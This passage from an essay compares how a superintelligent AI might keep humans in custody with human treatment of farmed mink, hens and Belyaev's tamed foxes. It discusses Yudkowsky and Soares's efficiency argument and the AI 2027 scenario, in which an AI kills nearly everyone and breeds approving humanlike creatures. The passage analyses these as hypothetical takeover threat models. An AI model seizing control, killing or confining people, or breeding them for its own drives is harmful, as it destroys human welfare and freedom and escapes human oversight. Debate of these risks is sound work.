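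The evidence on the cages as a whole is less divided. After a citizens' petition to end fur farming, the European Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority whether farmers could fix the main welfare problems. Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, concluded that in most cases farmers could not fix them in the current cages. For mink, these problems included restricted movement and the inability to explore or forage. Replacing the cages would cost a farmer more without producing more fur.

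An AI keeper would likewise have a practical reason to meet some human needs and not others. If it wanted a healthy breeding population, it would have to provide food, medicine and enough company for people to have children. If it kept people for scientific purposes, as Kokotajlo suggested, their freedom would depend on the experiment. An AI studying how people live undisturbed would have to leave them alone, but one studying how they behave in a famine would have to starve them.

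### The efficiency argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argue that a superintelligence would not keep people happy, healthy and free for the sake of something they produce, such as art or truth. It would do so only if it cared about them directly. Their argument appears in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and responds to people who hope that an AI would keep humans around because it valued what they produce.

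They use symmetry as their example, because fewer people have warm feelings about it. Suppose an AI valued symmetry, and someone argued that it would spare humans because the human body is symmetrical. Yudkowsky and Soares see three problems:

1. The AI could rearrange the atoms in a human body into something more symmetrical.
2. Even if its notion of symmetry somehow required humans, it could clone the most symmetrical person or engineer better ones, so it would not need the people alive now.
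3. Even if it kept people, it could keep more of them by storing them cheaply than by letting them run around.

Farm animals illustrate the last two steps. Hens are the cheapest source of eggs, so companies that cared mainly about the number of eggs kept them in very unpleasant conditions. Breeders also replaced the hens of a thousand years ago with faster layers, and produced meat birds with breasts so heavy that some cannot walk. Even farmers who know their cattle individually do not let them choose their mates. Yudkowsky and Soares expect farmers to keep far fewer cows if synthetic beef becomes cheap.

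The argument is convincing for a keeper that wants as much as possible of some product, but less so for one with modest wants. Someone who enjoys watching birds puts up a feeder without trying to maximise the number of birds. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that an AI with a mild interest in humans would give them up whenever it had a better use for the land, much as the birdwatcher would take down the feeder to build a garage.

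Their argument also counts against more lurid predictions, such as humans being farmed. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026), an essay by the campaign group Rise for Animals, suggests that this may be more frightening than extinction. But if humans are almost never the most efficient way to get anything, an AI would have little reason to farm them for long.

### Whether a little care would be enough

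Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the situation would be different if an AI cared about human welfare for its own sake. They point out that campaigners could improve conditions for hens only because some people with some power cared about hens. If an AI kept humans, only the AI could be the one with power who cared. In *Its Favorite Things*, another page of the supplement, they say that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little.

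Paul Christiano, who used to lead AI safety research at OpenAI, is more hopeful. Most people care slightly about the wishes of creatures much weaker than themselves, and he thinks an AI might too. Even a slight preference could be enough for a superintelligence to spare the Earth, because it would give up almost nothing by doing so if it could use the resources of other stars.

Yudkowsky replied to this kind of argument in a 2024 essay. The Earth catches roughly one part in two billion of the sun's light, so an AI would seem to give up little by leaving it alone. Yudkowsky answered that Bernard Arnault, then worth about $170 billion, would not give a stranger $77 just because that was an equally small share of his wealth. He is right that the smallness of a sacrifice is not a reason to make it. But rich people often give far more than that to causes they care about only a little, so the analogy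 doesn't settle whether an AI would care a little about humans.

Sparing humans might also seem to take a lot of resources at the time, even if it took few in the long run. In one ending of AI 2027, the scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, the AI spends about three months building factories and solar panels around people, then kills nearly everyone because they are in the way. It keeps genomes and some brain scans in storage. An AI that cared slightly about humanity might think storing these was enough to preserve it.

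Even if slight care led an AI to keep people alive, the quality of their lives would probably depend on what else it wanted from them. Many people care a little about both hens and wild elephants. They eat the hens' eggs, and their concern has mostly led to somewhat better cages. Most of them want nothing from elephants except that they go on existing, and their concern has helped to pay for reserves. By this reasoning, a superintelligence that cared slightly about people would treat them better if it needed nothing from them. Yudkowsky and Soares have given good reasons to think that a superintelligence would not need anything from people.

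### Wild-caught and captive-born animals

Keepers also change the animals they keep, even when they don't mean to. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999), an article about a Siberian breeding programme, reports that only eight of 50 river otters caught in the wild contributed to the next generation. These eight showed little fear or aggression towards people. Among wild-caught grey rats, only 14% had offspring that lived to adulthood.

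Captive-born animals differ from wild-caught ones for at least two reasons. They grew up around people and have never known anything else. They are also a biased sample of their species, because their parents were among the minority that tolerated captivity well enough to breed. Nielsen and colleagues similarly distinguish a tame animal, which fears people less, largely because of its own experiences, from a domesticated population, which has changed genetically over many generations.

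Being born in captivity doesn't guarantee an easier life, as the early deaths of zoo-born Asian elephants show. But if it does make captivity easier to bear, studies of captive-born animals will tend to understate how hard captivity is on animals taken from the wild. The first generation of humans in AI custody would resemble the otters more than later generations would.

Something similar could happen to humans even if the keeper didn't plan it. Some people would refuse to have children in captivity, and others would have large families. If the two groups differed even slightly in inherited temperament, later generations would be a little more accepting of captivity. This is speculative, since people have many reasons for having children or not, and what parents teach would probably change faster than genes.

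### Forty years of friendlier foxes

The best-known attempt to change an animal's temperament by breeding began in Novosibirsk in 1959. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev thought that the floppy ears, white patches and curly tails of many domestic animals were side effects of selection for tameness. He started with 30 male silver foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia, and bred only from the tamest.

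According to Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start and ran it after Belyaev's death, an experimenter offered each pup food once a month while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the team sorted the foxes into three classes. Class III foxes fled or bit, Class II foxes put up with handling, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation, the team had to add an "elite" class for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. In the years before she wrote, the team let only 4% or 5% of males and about 20% of females breed. Staff did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that any change would come from breeding.

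The first figure in this table comes from Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, the experimenters' own account, and the rest come from Trut's article.

| Generation | Share of foxes in the elite class |
|---|---|
| 6th | 2% |
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| 30th to 35th | 70–80% |

The foxes' stress responses changed too. Ordinary fox pups begin to fear unfamiliar things at about six weeks, but the selected pups began at nine weeks or later. After 12 generations, the selected foxes' resting levels of corticosteroids, the group of stress hormones that includes cortisol, were slightly more than half those of unselected foxes. After 28 to 30 generations, these levels had halved again. The selected foxes' brains also contained more serotonin, which is thought to restrain aggression.

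### What the critics dispute

Trut reported that the foxes Belyaev started with were already tamer than wild ones, though many people retell the experiment as wild foxes becoming pets in ten generations. Lord and colleagues traced the population back to the Prince Edward Island farms that Dalton and Oulton had started. People had been breeding these foxes for their looks and behaviour for about seventy years before Belyaev began, and a photograph from 1922 shows a farmer there holding one in his arms. Belyaev was therefore mostly bringing out existing differences, which helps to explain why the foxes changed so quickly.

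Most of the physical traits had also appeared in Canada before the experiment. White patches affected 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, but floppy ears affected about 0.2% of both groups. In such small populations, chance alone can make a trait common. Lord and colleagues found no species in which a physical trait met all three of their conditions: it appeared or spread when selection for tameness began, became more common in the selected animals, and was more likely in the tamer individuals.

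Trut disputes this in Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, though she accepts that under 10% of farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive to begin with. Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accept some of the points about the foxes' origins but think the conditions are too strict. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, reply that domestic animals share increased tameness because tameness is part of what people mean by "domestic", and that evidence for other shared traits is weak.

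This dispute is mainly about ears, tails and skulls. The critics accept that the selected foxes inherit differences in social behaviour, which are what matter for humans in custody. But the history suggests that wild-caught foxes would have changed more slowly, if they had bred at all.

### Calmer animals with the same needs

A fox that fears people less probably has a better life in a cage than one that panics whenever a keeper walks by, but the cage is still bare. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that domestication mostly changes how easily something sets off a behaviour and leaves the basic motivation in place. Domestic pigs are less active than wild boar but still want to build nests. Junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, became calmer when experimenters bred them to fear humans less, but they were just as motivated to perch and dust bathe. The mink still wanted a pool after more than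 seventy generations in captivity.

The foxes also suggest that breeding for contentment can create new wants. Unlike wild foxes, the elite foxes craved human company, and pups in a group snarled at one another as they competed for it. Yet most of the elite foxes lived in cages and saw people only briefly, because longer contact would have spoiled the experiment.

Keepers do not always make such changes, even when they cost little. Researchers tested 26,371 farmed mink and found that about 19% of the variation in their curiosity and fearfulness was heritable, and that farmers could breed calmer mink without reducing litter size or pelt quality. Nielsen and colleagues say that some countries recommend this, but that farmers may not do it.

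They consider such breeding one possible way to make handling less stressful. Trut also mentions selling some of her foxes to Scandinavian fur breeders. Animal-rights groups had pressed these breeders to develop animals that did not suffer stress in captivity. The breeders could respond to that pressure by changing the foxes without changing the cages.

### Corgis and wolves

*AI 2027* describes an extreme version of this idea. Humanlike creatures, which it compares to corgis, appear only after humanity is gone. They sit all day in something like an office, reading reports of what the AI is doing and excitedly approving. The AI keeps them because this satisfies some of its drives. Yudkowsky and Soares predict much the same thing in their second step, since an AI that wanted human approval could engineer a more reliable source of it than humans.

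On one reading, such creatures solve the welfare problem. A corgi can be content in a house that would make a wolf miserable. If humanlike creatures enjoyed their offices, had no urge to leave and were healthy, they would score well on any welfare measure based on feelings. They also couldn't complain that the AI should have made them different, because then other creatures would have existed instead. The same reasoning supports gentler changes. If a keeper could make people less prone to panic or despair, refusing to do so just to keep them as they were might be cruel.

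The other reading is that breeding for contentment replaces the people who were to be preserved. If every wolf died and corgis survived, few conservationists would say the wolf had been saved. Farming already has a version of this problem. The philosopher Paul Thompson has written about a strain of hens that are born blind and seem less troubled by crowding. If suffering were all that mattered, farmers with crowded sheds should switch to blind hens, but most people find the idea repugnant.

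Both readings seem partly right, because the changes differ in kind. A fox benefits from losing its fear of a keeper who means it no harm, because the fear was of no use to it. A person who no longer wanted to decide where to live would be easier to keep content, but would have lost something that many people value for its own sake. It also matters who chooses the change. Few people would call taking drugs for anxiety replacement. Someone who took a drug to make captivity bearable would have chosen that change herself, but her grandchildren would have no choice if the keeper bred them not to want freedom.

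Breeding would also be hard on the people who lived through it. Thirty to 35 human generations take about 750 to 1,000 years, and selection as strict as Belyaev's would stop about 95% of men and 80% of women in each generation from having children. The Siberian team paid for much of its work by selling the pelts of the foxes it rejected. An AI that engineered new people directly could avoid the long wait, but it would then not need the existing ones, and in *AI 2027* the AI had already killed them.
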